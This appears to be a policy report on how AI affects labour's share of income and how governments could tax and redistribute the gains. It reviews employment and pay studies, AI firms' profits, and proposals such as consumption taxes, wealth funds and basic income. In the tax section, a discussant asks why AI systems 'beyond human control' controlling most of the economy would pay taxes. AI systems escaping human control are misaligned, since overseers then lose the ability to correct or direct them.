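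The point about taxes and housing is sound. The comparison with dividends is misleading, because shareholders own the profits that companies keep as well as those they pay out, and total after-tax profits grew by 113%. Long treats retained profits, which grew by 168%, as money for reinvestment. But retained profits include money spent on share buybacks, because national accounts do not count buybacks as dividends, and large American companies now spend more on buybacks than on dividends.

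An earlier ITIF article, *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, argues that displaced workers will find new occupations, as they have before, and that labour's share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 points a year over 73 years. But labour's share could still fall even if new jobs prevent mass unemployment. The 73-year average is also a poor guide to a period in which the share has fallen by a point or more within a year.

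### Outside the United States

Firms in other rich countries can buy the same AI systems, yet labour shares have not fallen everywhere. In the euro area, pay per employee rose by about 4.5% in 2024, the price of output by about 3%, and productivity hardly at all, according to the European Central Bank. Subtracting price and productivity growth from pay growth implies that the labour share rose by about 1.5%, or nearly one percentage point. The same calculation gives a smaller rise for 2025. European workers were recovering what they had lost when prices jumped in 2022, and AI seems to have done little to prevent that.

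Europe is an imperfect comparison because its firms adopted AI more slowly and few of the companies that sell AI are based there. Still, the contrast suggests that wage bargaining and inflation can matter more than AI over a few years. The International Labour Organization's figures show that the global labour share fell during the pandemic and then stayed flat until 2024.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

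The best-known evidence of harm to workers comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly data from ADP, a large payroll company, on millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment in each occupation by workers' age.

Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6% to 9%. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where they used it mainly as an aid.

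A struggling company might cut jobs across all occupations for reasons unrelated to AI. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers at the same firm in the same month. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI still fell 13% relative to that of young workers in the least exposed ones.

This design cannot rule out a shock that hit beginners in certain occupations at every firm. For example, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies stopped hiring after expanding too fast during the pandemic. The pattern remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so this explanation is less likely but still possible.

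A second study, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), compares firms that adopted generative AI with those that did not, using résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It counts firms as adopters if they advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Adopters mostly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing the ones they had. But adopters differ from other firms in many ways, and may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

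Economy-wide studies find much less. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to calculate what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore the mix of late 2022. Nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the mix had changed only about one percentage point more than it had over a similar period in the early years of the internet. Some of the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

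Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which sells AI models, used the same survey in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They measured exposure to AI partly by what people use Anthropic's models for, and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. They also found tentative signs that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations, though this result was of borderline statistical significance.

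These findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force, so a 13% fall in their employment would barely change a national average. Someone who never gets a first job in programming may take another job or stay in education, and so would not be counted as an unemployed programmer. The evidence fits a slowdown in entry-level hiring in some professions better than it fits mass displacement or no effect.

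Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr reached a similar judgement in November 2026. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that he saw "relatively little displacement" so far, but also signs that AI was substituting for younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. IANS's *US* (2026) reports that he also saw "significant evidence" that AI was making some workers more productive and creating new occupations.

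### What has happened to pay

The most informative study of pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's earnings. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They looked at changes after AI chatbots appeared, comparing workers who used them with workers who didn't, and workplaces that encouraged their use with workplaces that didn't. By the end of 2024, they could rule out average effects larger than 1% on either earnings or hours.

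Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of this gain reached workers as higher pay. For someone who earns $60,000 a year, the time saved would be worth $1,800 and the extra pay would be $54 to $126.

The study does not show that employers kept the rest. Some workers may have used the time they saved to have easier days. Some spent it on work that AI had created, such as teachers checking whether pupils had used a chatbot for their homework. Danish wages also follow collective agreements that take years to renegotiate. The result does show that individual workers do not automatically earn more when they become faster.

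American wage data are more mixed. The payroll study found little difference in pay growth between exposed and unexposed occupations, which suggests firms adjusted by hiring fewer people. J. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found in early 2026 that wages had grown faster than average in the industries most exposed to AI. He argues that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than experience. Exposure tends to raise pay in occupations where experienced workers earn much more than beginners, and to lower it where experience matters little. If he is right, AI has so far moved income between workers as well as from workers to owners.

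All this research covers weaker technology than we have now. The Danish data end in 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot that answered questions. Today's systems can complete much longer pieces of work alone, so a finding of no effect through 2024 is weak evidence about 2027.

### Announced "AI layoffs"

Companies' announcements seem to offer more direct evidence. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons American employers give for planned job cuts. In 2025, employers cited AI for about 55,000 cuts, which was under 5% of the 1.2 million they announced and about 0.3% of the roughly 20 million layoffs and dismissals in the United States each year.

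Companies that attribute layoffs to AI may have other reasons for them. Blaming AI lets a chief executive sound forward-looking and avoid having to explain weak sales or excessive hiring. Some companies also cut staff to help pay for data centres, so AI causes those layoffs without doing the workers' jobs. A company can also change its mind. The Swedish payments firm Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, but in 2025 it began recruiting people again because quality had suffered.

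Layoff announcements can also understate the effect of AI, because a firm can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. In early December 2026 new claims for unemployment benefits were at multi-decade lows, as International Business Times reported, yet hiring was weak. Counting layoffs in such a labour market misses the people most likely to lose out, those still looking for their first job.

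### Which owners gain

Among firms that sell AI, the clearest winners are the hardware suppliers. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models, had sales of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026 and a net profit of about $120 billion, or 56% of sales.

The companies that develop the models have grown just as dramatically but made much less profit. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 but spent about $8 billion more cash than it received, CNBC reported in February 2026. In late 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for computing. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and it too was relying on investors to pay for its expansion.

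So far, investors in AI developers have been subsidising the developers' users and suppliers. These investors have still become much richer on paper. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 and Anthropic at $380 billion four months later. The labour share excludes these capital gains, which reflect expected future profits and would shrink if those profits did not materialise.

Part of the money America spends on AI goes abroad. Roytburg reports that American net imports of the large computers used for AI have reached an annual rate of $450 billion, compared with about $50 billion a year until 2023. Buying an imported server adds nothing to American GDP, because the server is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import. Owners and workers abroad, many of them in Taiwan, receive much of the income from making these servers. Some American workers also gain, since data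 centres have kept construction and parts of manufacturing busy.

The gains to firms that use AI are harder to assess because their accounts do not separate its effects from those of everything else they do. Daco expects large, integrated firms to gain first, while smaller ones face higher interest rates and persistent cost pressures. He sees a precedent in the 1990s, when a few technology companies did most of the investing and received most of the early returns. Cheaper software then spread through the economy, and wages rose afterward. The benefits of AI may not spread on the same timetable.

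### Do the gains reach consumers instead?

Many economists expect competition to pass the gains from AI on to customers. Their best evidence is *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), in which the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept 2.2% of the value of new technology. The estimate covers American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001, and counts only profits above the normal return on investment.

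This number comes from two estimates. Innovators at first keep about 7% of what their innovation saves, and competitors then reduce that profit by about 20% a year. Suppose an invention saves the economy $100 a year for ever. The inventor earns $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. Discounted at 9% a year, the inventor's profits are worth about $26 today and the savings about $1,210, so the inventor's share is 2.2%.

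If AI follows this pattern, its developers will keep very little of the value they create. But Nordhaus's estimate measures how gains are split between innovators and customers, not between capital and labour. It leaves out the normal return on machines, which is also capital income. In the task model with freely supplied capital, capital income rose by 27% without anyone earning more than a normal return. Innovators can therefore keep 2% of the gains while the labour share falls substantially.

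Lower prices also help people in proportion to what they spend, whereas automation can take away most of one person's income. If AI cuts consumer prices by 2%, a household that spends $50,000 a year saves $1,000. A displaced worker who earned $60,000 a year and finds a new job that pays 15% less loses $9,000 a year. This mattered less in the decades that Nordhaus studied because most people's wages rose faster than prices.

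His figure is also an average across technologies, most of which came from many firms and were fairly easy to copy. Whether AI resembles them depends on how much competition its suppliers face.

### Cheap models and scarce chips

The price of using AI models has fallen faster than that of almost any earlier technology. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. Processing a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Customers' bills have fallen much less, because people switch to better models, which use many more tokens for each task.

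Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model and charged about $2 per million tokens of output, compared with OpenAI's $60. Later that year, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. A developer that charges far more than its costs therefore risks losing customers within months, much faster than Nordhaus's rate of 20% a year.

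Even so, most of the money goes to a few firms. The investment company Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what businesses spent on language models in 2025, and that open-weight models accounted for 11% of use. Three strong rivals can still compete hard on price, and they have to restrain their prices because customers could switch to a free open-weight model, even if few do. There is less competition among the companies that supply the hardware. Nvidia dominates AI chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them.

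Nvidia's margin is a share of sales, not of the total value its chips create, so it is not directly comparable with Nordhaus's 2.2%. But it shows that profits well above the normal return can last several years when customers have few alternatives. Such profits also attract rivals, and Google, Amazon and AMD all make competing chips.

Barr said in his November speech that competition between AI companies had so far kept access fairly broad. If it continued, the technology could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that helps small businesses acquire skills they could not otherwise afford. He said the gains would flow to the owners of a few companies, and the labour share would keep falling, if those companies came to dominate.

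Governments can partly influence which of these happens. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank, has long argued that patents and copyrights, rather than technology, have moved much income towards the top. By his reasoning, AI companies will earn lasting monopoly profits only if governments protect them from imitators, so weakening that protection could achieve some of what others want to achieve through taxes.

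Weaker protection would make AI cheaper, but workers would not necessarily benefit. A price cut first benefits the firm that uses the model. An insurer whose AI costs fall from $30 to $3 per claim keeps the $27 unless competition from other insurers forces it to lower its premiums. Cheaper AI also makes it profitable to automate tasks that people still do, which lowers the labour share. Workers' share of income could therefore fall even if competition between AI developers eliminated their profits.

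## How much would have to be redistributed, and how could it be raised?

Even if labour's share of income collapsed, workers might not need enormous transfers, because a small share of a much larger economy can still be a lot of money. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, Tabarrok (2026) calculates how far the share could fall before workers as a group earned less than they would have without AI.

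### The size of the transfer

Suppose income per person starts at 100, of which workers receive 60. Without AI, income grows by 2% a year and reaches 121.9 after ten years, when workers' 60% share comes to 73.1. If AI raises growth to 5% a year, income reaches 162.9, and workers need only 73.1/162.9, or 44.9%, to earn as much as they would have without AI. At 10% growth, income reaches 259.4, and they need only 28.2%.

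Tabarrok applies the method to three views of AI's future. The most pessimistic about growth draws on Acemoglu's work, the middle one is close to Tabarrok's own view, and the most dramatic follows Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The income columns below follow from Tabarrok's growth rates and labour shares.

| After ten years | Growth per year | Labour share | Workers' income | Owners' income | Transfer needed |
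|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 60% | 73 | 49 | none |
| AI replaces few workers | 2.1% | 56.6% | 70 | 53 | 2.7% of GDP |
| AI also creates new work | 4.1% | 51.4% | 77 | 73 | none |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 59 | 200 | 5.3% of GDP |

In the bottom row, workers have 13.7 less than the 73.1 they would have had, a shortfall equal to 5.3% of total income. The United States already spends about that share of GDP on Social Security, its public pension system.

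The amount that would have to be redistributed depends heavily on economic growth. If labour's share fell to 22.9% while the economy grew by 5% a year, the transfer would have to be 22% of GDP, and at 2% growth it would have to be 37%. Tabarrok accepts that redistribution would be very difficult in such a case. Growth could also come several years after people lost their jobs, and until then there would be no extra income to compensate them.

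Total labour income can also stay the same while some workers lose heavily, as Tabarrok acknowledges. With 5% growth and a labour share of 44.9%, his method gives a transfer of zero. But if a tenth of workers lost half their pay and everyone else gained 5.6%, total labour income would be unchanged, and making up the losses would still cost 2.2% of GDP.

The benchmark is modest because it gives workers none of the gain from AI. After the transfer in the bottom row, workers have 73, the same as they would have had without AI. Owners have 186 instead of 49, though they would have to spend part of this replacing worn-out machines. Giving workers half of the extra income would take a transfer of 32% of GDP, and restoring their 60% share would take 37%.

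Jackson and Kanik find that whether taxes rise or fall as AI improves can depend on the government's target. In their model, the government taxes the workers who build AI and pays the workers whom AI replaces. If it only wants to preserve the displaced workers' old standard of living, the tax rate rises at first, then falls because the same sum becomes a smaller share of growing incomes. If it wants everyone to gain in proportion, the rate keeps rising. They also find that if a single firm dominates the AI industry, its profits are at first too small even to preserve displaced workers' old living standards, but later become large enough to do so.

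Tabarrok suggests that much of the compensation could come from cutting federal payroll taxes, which raise about 6% of GDP, and replacing them with a broad consumption tax. This would help least in the scenario where workers need the most compensation, in which labour's share falls to 22.9%. Payroll taxes of 6% of GDP take a tenth of labour income when labour's share is 60%, but in that scenario a tenth of labour income is only 2.3% of GDP. Abolishing the tax would therefore give workers less than half of the 5.3% of GDP they need, and they would have to pay some of the new consumption tax. The government would have to send them the rest in cash.

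### What automation does to the budget

Governments rely on taxing labour, so a falling labour share can weaken their finances just as more people need help. Bastani and colleagues estimate the effect for the European Union, using a budget equation in which every item is a share of value added, meaning the value of what the economy produces after subtracting the goods and services that businesses buy from one another:

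deficit = public services − (labour tax rate × labour share) − (capital tax rate × capital share) − (consumption tax rate × private consumption) − other items

The deficit here leaves out interest on government debt. "Other items" are the remaining taxes minus cash benefits and other spending, and the study assumes they grow at the same rate as the economy.

In 2023 the EU's effective tax rate was 37% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income. Each percentage point of income that moves from labour to capital therefore reduces tax revenue by about 0.17 percentage points of value added. In the study's main scenario, firms automate another five percentage points of private-sector tasks and public services automate half as much. The effect on the budget depends on what governments do with health care, education and other public services as the country grows richer. The budget figures are in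 percentage points of value added, and a plus sign means a larger deficit.

| | Services grow with demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +12.3% | +14.0% |
| Quantity of public services | +11.3% | no change |
| Effect of spending on the deficit | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Effect of the smaller labour share | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Change in the deficit | +0.87 | −1.54 |

Tax revenue rises in both columns, but more slowly than the economy. In the left-hand column, people want more health care and education as their incomes grow, and governments provide it, so spending grows as fast as the economy and revenue falls behind. In the right-hand column, governments provide the same number of school places and hospital treatments as before, so spending on them falls as a share of the economy, and it falls by more than revenue does.

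Few electorates would accept the second outcome for long, since private consumption would grow by 17% while public services would not improve. As a compromise, services could grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit, though people would want more than that.

This weakens one argument for leaving taxes alone. ITIF (2026) advises governments not to change the tax base in anticipation of a falling labour share, and supports this with a model of how far the share would have to fall before tax revenue fell. But a government's revenue can rise and still not cover what voters expect from a richer country.

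The European estimate assumes that pensions and other cash benefits keep up with the economy. If they rose only with prices, their share of value added would fall by about 2 points, more than offsetting the larger deficit, but pensioners would fall behind everyone else. The model also assumes full employment, so it leaves out any extra spending on people who lose their jobs. The effect ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia, mainly because some countries tax labour much more heavily than capital and others only slightly more.

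Automating public services faster would not solve the problem. If hospitals and schools automated as quickly as private firms, and services grew with demand, the deficit would rise by 0.92 points instead of 0.87. Each service would cost less, but all the extra growth would go to lightly taxed capital, and people would want more services because the country was richer.

### Rents, normal returns and consumption

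The obvious way to raise the money is to tax capital more. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives different advice depending on whether the tax falls on the normal return, which is the minimum investors need in order to invest, or on rent, which is any return above that.

Suppose investors need a return of 8%. One planned data centre will earn 8%, and another, which has sole access to cheap power, will earn 30%. A 25% tax on all returns leaves the first data centre with 6%, so nobody builds it. A 50% tax on rent, meaning returns above the 8% investors need, takes nothing from the first and leaves the second with 19%, so it raises money and both still get built.

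In practice, it is hard to tell rent from a reward for risk. Suppose investors put $100 into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth pays back $1,100, so the investors earn 10% overall. A tax office that looks only at the winner would count everything above a 10% return, or $990, as rent. If it took half of that, it would collect $495 and leave the investors with $605 from the $1,000 they put in. They would not invest on those terms again. To avoid this, the government would have to refund part of the losses on the other nine, which few governments would want to do.

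Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on rent to become more valuable as capital's share grows, but they would not raise most revenue that way. They would rely on consumption taxes while people are still the main consumers. They reason that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. With a 25% consumption tax, $100 buys $80 of goods, whether the $100 came from a job or an inheritance. The tax therefore reaches people who live off capital, and it still raises revenue when wages shrink.

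A consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged. At an interest rate of 5%, somebody who puts off spending $100 for a year has $105. If the tax takes 20% of what she spends, she can buy $80 of goods now or $84 next year, which is still 5% more. A 20% tax on interest would cut her reward for waiting to 4%.

Labour taxes cannot do the same job in an automated economy, however high they go. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

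maximum revenue = *L* / (1 + *εL*)

where *L* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their work when they keep less of their pay. With *ε* at 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, but under 10% when it is 10%. American governments now collect about 25% of GDP in taxes of all kinds. Once labour's share fell below about 29%, no tax on labour could raise that much, and even at 29% the rate would have to be nearly 90%.

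A consumption tax can leave poorer people better off, depending on how the government uses the revenue. The usual objection is that poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so the tax takes a larger share of it. But suppose nine households spend $30,000 a year each and one spends $300,000. A 25% tax raises $142,500. If the government divides this equally, each household receives $14,250, and the nine poorer ones each gain $6,750 after tax. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, agree that such a scheme would reduce income inequality, but find that a tax aimed specifically at capital would reduce it more.

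Consumption tax rates also have practical limits. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all American taxes would require a consumption tax of about 37.5%, and higher rates encourage people to evade the tax or do more for themselves at home. If these problems keep the rate too low, Korinek and Lockwood accept a tax on the normal return to capital as a second-best way to reduce inequality.

They judge taxes on AI by the same principles. A tax on the tokens or robot services that households buy is a consumption tax, and governments could collect it through value-added tax, which businesses can reclaim. They would keep in reserve a tax on computing hardware or on robots that firms use in production, because it discourages investment.

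They would tax AI capital directly only at a later stage, when AI systems control most of the economy and use most of its output to expand, leaving too little human consumption to tax. They compare the government's choice to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%, so a more patient society would tax it less.

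Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, reasonably asks why AI systems beyond human control would agree to pay taxes. The model assumes that the government can still collect them. He is also less worried about taxing capital while people remain in charge. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, and he thinks such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate. That benefit could outweigh some lost investment, especially if the owners of AI became far richer than everyone else.

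### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel go further than Korinek and Lockwood and propose a high, progressive global tax on capital. They accept that in a fully automated economy a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would raise money without discouraging saving. But they object that it would leave ownership as concentrated as before, which matters to them because owning the means of production brings political power as well as income. Rich people could also put off spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate.

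Trammell and Patel acknowledge that taxing capital can discourage saving. Today, lower saving makes a country poorer than it could have been but doesn't permanently slow its growth, because growth depends mainly on better technology. Under full automation, machines could build more machines without needing more workers, so lower saving would permanently slow growth. Trammell and Patel would therefore tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they had saved in case they lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would.

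Taxing land and other natural resources would avoid these problems, since nobody can make less land or move it abroad. But natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income. Even a tax that took all of that income could not contain inequality if most of the other 95% went to a few owners.

Albrecht replies that a capital tax could hurt the workers it is meant to help, even if every country adopted it. If savers require a certain return after tax, they will save less until capital becomes scarce enough to earn that return after the tax is paid. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

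Suppose, for example, that output is 100, labour's share is 60%, machines lose 6% of their value each year, and savers require a 4% return after that loss. If the government taxes the return at 20% and savers respond fully, the return before tax has to rise from 4% to 5% to leave them with 4% after tax. With the Cobb-Douglas technology of the task model, the capital stock then shrinks by about 15%.

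| | No tax | Tax, savers respond fully | Tax, saving unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93.8 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 56.3 | 60 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Wages plus revenue | 60 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Owners' net income | 16 | 13.7 | 12.8 |

In the middle column, workers lose slightly even if they receive all the revenue, while in the last column the owners pay the whole tax. The actual outcome depends on how much people cut their saving when the return falls, which economists also dispute in the debate over the American tax code.

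Albrecht's case is strongest for the period when AI is spreading but most people still earn wages. It applies less to the progressive tax that Trammell and Patel actually propose, which would spare smaller savers. If those savers were as patient as the rich, they would have good reason to finance the machines that the rich no longer did, and wages would fall less. That could take decades, however, since most households have little to invest. Under full automation, hardly any wages would be left to protect, so the tax would slow growth rather than lower pay.

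### Cash for everyone

The simplest way for a government to share the money is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Paying each of roughly 270 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or nearly 10% of GDP. The net cost would be smaller, because many people would pay as much in extra tax as they received.

Growiec and colleagues point out that paying everyone the same amount does not by itself narrow the dollar gap between rich and poor, so the effect depends largely on who pays for it. They also warn that a fixed sum would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy, so they would have the payment rise with capital income.

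Trials have found that such payments reduce work slightly or not at all. In the largest American trial, which Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and were about two percentage points less likely to have a job. OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to pay for the trial. In Germany, researchers gave more than 100 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years and found no significant change in how much they worked. Growiec and colleagues, who summarise this research, also note gains in well-being and financial security.

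These trials cannot show what a permanent, national basic income would do. The recipients knew the money would stop, so few had reason to give up a career. No one had to pay the higher taxes that a national scheme would require.

Alaska offers better evidence on the effects of permanent payments, though the sums are smaller. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on its oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states. They found no effect on the share of people in work, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less but that residents' extra spending created jobs for others. Although the dividend is popular, since 2016 governors and legislators have repeatedly paid less than the traditional formula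 would have given, to help fund other state spending.

Weinzierl doubts that cash alone would help a society in which most people had lost their careers. He would rather subsidise work, including meaningful work that nobody pays for today. Korinek and Lockwood cite research suggesting that subsidising work makes sense only if it has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as structure in their lives or stronger communities. Otherwise people are better off receiving cash and choosing for themselves whether to work. A wage subsidy also doesn't help people whom no employer would hire at any wage, and under full automation that could be nearly everyone.

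### Sharing ownership

Governments could instead give people a stake in the capital itself. A public wealth fund holds shares on behalf of citizens and pays them, or the government, some of the returns. Norway has built the largest from its oil and gas income. It is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian, and invests entirely abroad.

A fund works as insurance against an uncertain future. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little but workers keep their jobs. If AI replaces workers and profits rise sharply, the fund grows just as revenue from labour taxes falls. Korinek and Lockwood add that a government that owns shares can receive part of the normal return without taxing it, and so without discouraging investment.

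Getting the shares would be difficult. In Tabarrok's most dramatic scenario, the transfer is 5.3% of GDP a year. A fund that could afford to distribute 4% of its value each year would have to be worth about a third more than annual GDP to pay that, or around $44 trillion for today's American economy. If the government bought the shares at market prices, those prices would already reflect the success investors expected, so citizens would gain only if AI companies did better than that.

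OpenAI proposed a fund of this kind in its April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. According to Brave New Coin, AI companies would provide some of the initial money, and the fund would invest in AI developers and in firms that use AI. All citizens would receive a share of the returns. OpenAI also suggests higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns", according to Fortune (2026), and raises the possibility of taxing automated labour. Its other ideas include trials of a shorter working week and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), safety nets that expand automatically.

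Goldman (2026) reports that critics called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI does have an interest in steering the debate from restricting AI towards sharing its profits. But the central ideas are close to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend for other reasons. A tax on sustained AI returns is an attempt to tax rent, and a diversified fund would spread the gains beyond the companies that build AI.

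Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed public ownership of large AI companies. How much this would redistribute depends on what the government paid for them. If it paid full value, it would redistribute nothing, because the public would be exchanging money for shares of equal value. If it paid nothing, the takeover would amount to a one-off tax on existing wealth. In economic theory such a tax is very efficient, because the wealth has already been saved and people can't avoid the tax by saving less. Korinek and Lockwood nonetheless consider it impractical, since owners would call it expropriation and investors would fear that the government might do it again.

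The developers are also too small, so far, to support a whole population. If a fund owned all of OpenAI and Anthropic, at their valuations of late 2025 and early 2026, and paid out 4% of their value each year, every American would receive about $100 a year. The payment would grow with the companies, but a fund that owned shares across the whole stock market would depend less on which firms ended up with the profits. Public ownership might appeal for other reasons, such as control over how companies develop AI, but it would also give the government a financial reason to regulate them leniently.

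Universal basic capital would give each person shares rather than a claim on a government fund. Growiec and colleagues favour it because it reduces inequality in ownership as well as income, and because the payments rise automatically with the capital stock. But they say people must not be able to sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who went on to control the firms. A share that nobody can sell is mostly a right to dividends, so this condition makes the scheme more like a public fund.

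Companies can also make windfall commitments, promising to give away part of any exceptionally large profits. These need no new tax, and a company may promise more readily while such profits are still remote. But a company can later change a voluntary promise. OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Anything above the caps would go to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%. The nonprofit may still become extremely rich, but it will no longer receive all returns above a fixed limit.

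### Capital that moves, and countries without AI companies

Investors can avoid a national capital tax by making their new investments in another country. Trammell and Patel argue that automation will make this easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes her about a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If it earns 100%, it takes her less than a year. Automated factories also need no local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere with enough energy.

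International agreement would help, but it is hard to sustain. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum corporate tax of 15%. In 2025, under pressure from Washington, the other G7 members agreed to exempt American multinationals from important parts of it. Trammell and Patel fear that enforcement will become even harder, because a tax haven that attracted enough automated industry could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

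Consumers move between countries much less easily than capital does, which is a practical reason to tax what people buy. A country can charge value-added tax on an AI subscription sold to its residents even if the seller is based abroad. Growiec and colleagues describe a similar idea for universal basic capital, in which companies would contribute according to their sales in each country, so moving their head office would not reduce what they owe.

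These methods matter most to countries that use AI but do not own it. Bastani and colleagues repeat their European calculation assuming that foreigners finance all the new capital. If governments tax only their own residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 points of value added instead of 0.87, because the foreign owners neither pay the capital tax nor spend their profits in Europe. If governments can tax capital where firms use it, the deficit rises by only 0.8 points. So for Europe, the right to tax foreign owners may be worth more than a higher rate on domestic ones. The problem could be entirely absent from inequality statistics. Growiec and colleagues observe that a country whose AI profits go abroad can look more equal because its richest capitalists live somewhere else.

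Rich countries without AI companies can at least buy shares in other countries' companies, as Norway does. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that affluent countries can hedge in some way against a fall in the value of human expertise, but that not all countries can. In a poor country with an income of $2,000 a person, buying $10,000 of foreign shares for each person would take five years of the country's entire income, and at a 4% payout each person would receive $400 a year.

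Poor countries would also lose the advantage that plentiful labour has given them in catching up. Natural resources would help some of them, but not enough, and foreigners own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's. A national basic income or wealth fund in the United States would do nothing for these countries unless Americans chose to share it. Trammell and Patel think that redistribution between countries would become more valuable than it is today, but they consider hoping for it even more utopian than hoping for a global tax.

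## Should automation itself be taxed?

An automation tax makes it more expensive to replace a worker, whereas a tax on profits or spending divides the gains after firms have automated. Bill Gates revived the idea in 2017, when he proposed that companies pay tax on robots that take people's jobs. Most economists who study taxation are wary of automation taxes, though several have found a case for a small one.

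### Why economists usually object

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved the production efficiency theorem. It holds that even a government that has to rely on harmful taxes should not tax the goods that firms use to make other goods. Robots and AI models are goods of this kind.

Suppose a worker costs $100 for a task and could do equally valuable work elsewhere, while a machine costs $80. A 30% tax raises the price of the machine to $104, so the firm keeps the worker. Society spends $20 more than it needs to, and the government collects nothing because the firm doesn't buy the machine. Without the tax, the government could tax the people who gain from the $20 saving and compensate the worker.

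In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht applies the theorem to computing power and considers whether governments should subsidise it instead. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) adds that automation lowers prices, which raises spending and creates jobs elsewhere. ITIF would prefer governments to fund training and better unemployment insurance. But the new jobs often go to different people, as they did when AT&T automated its switchboards, so the argument depends on how well governments can compensate workers who lose out.

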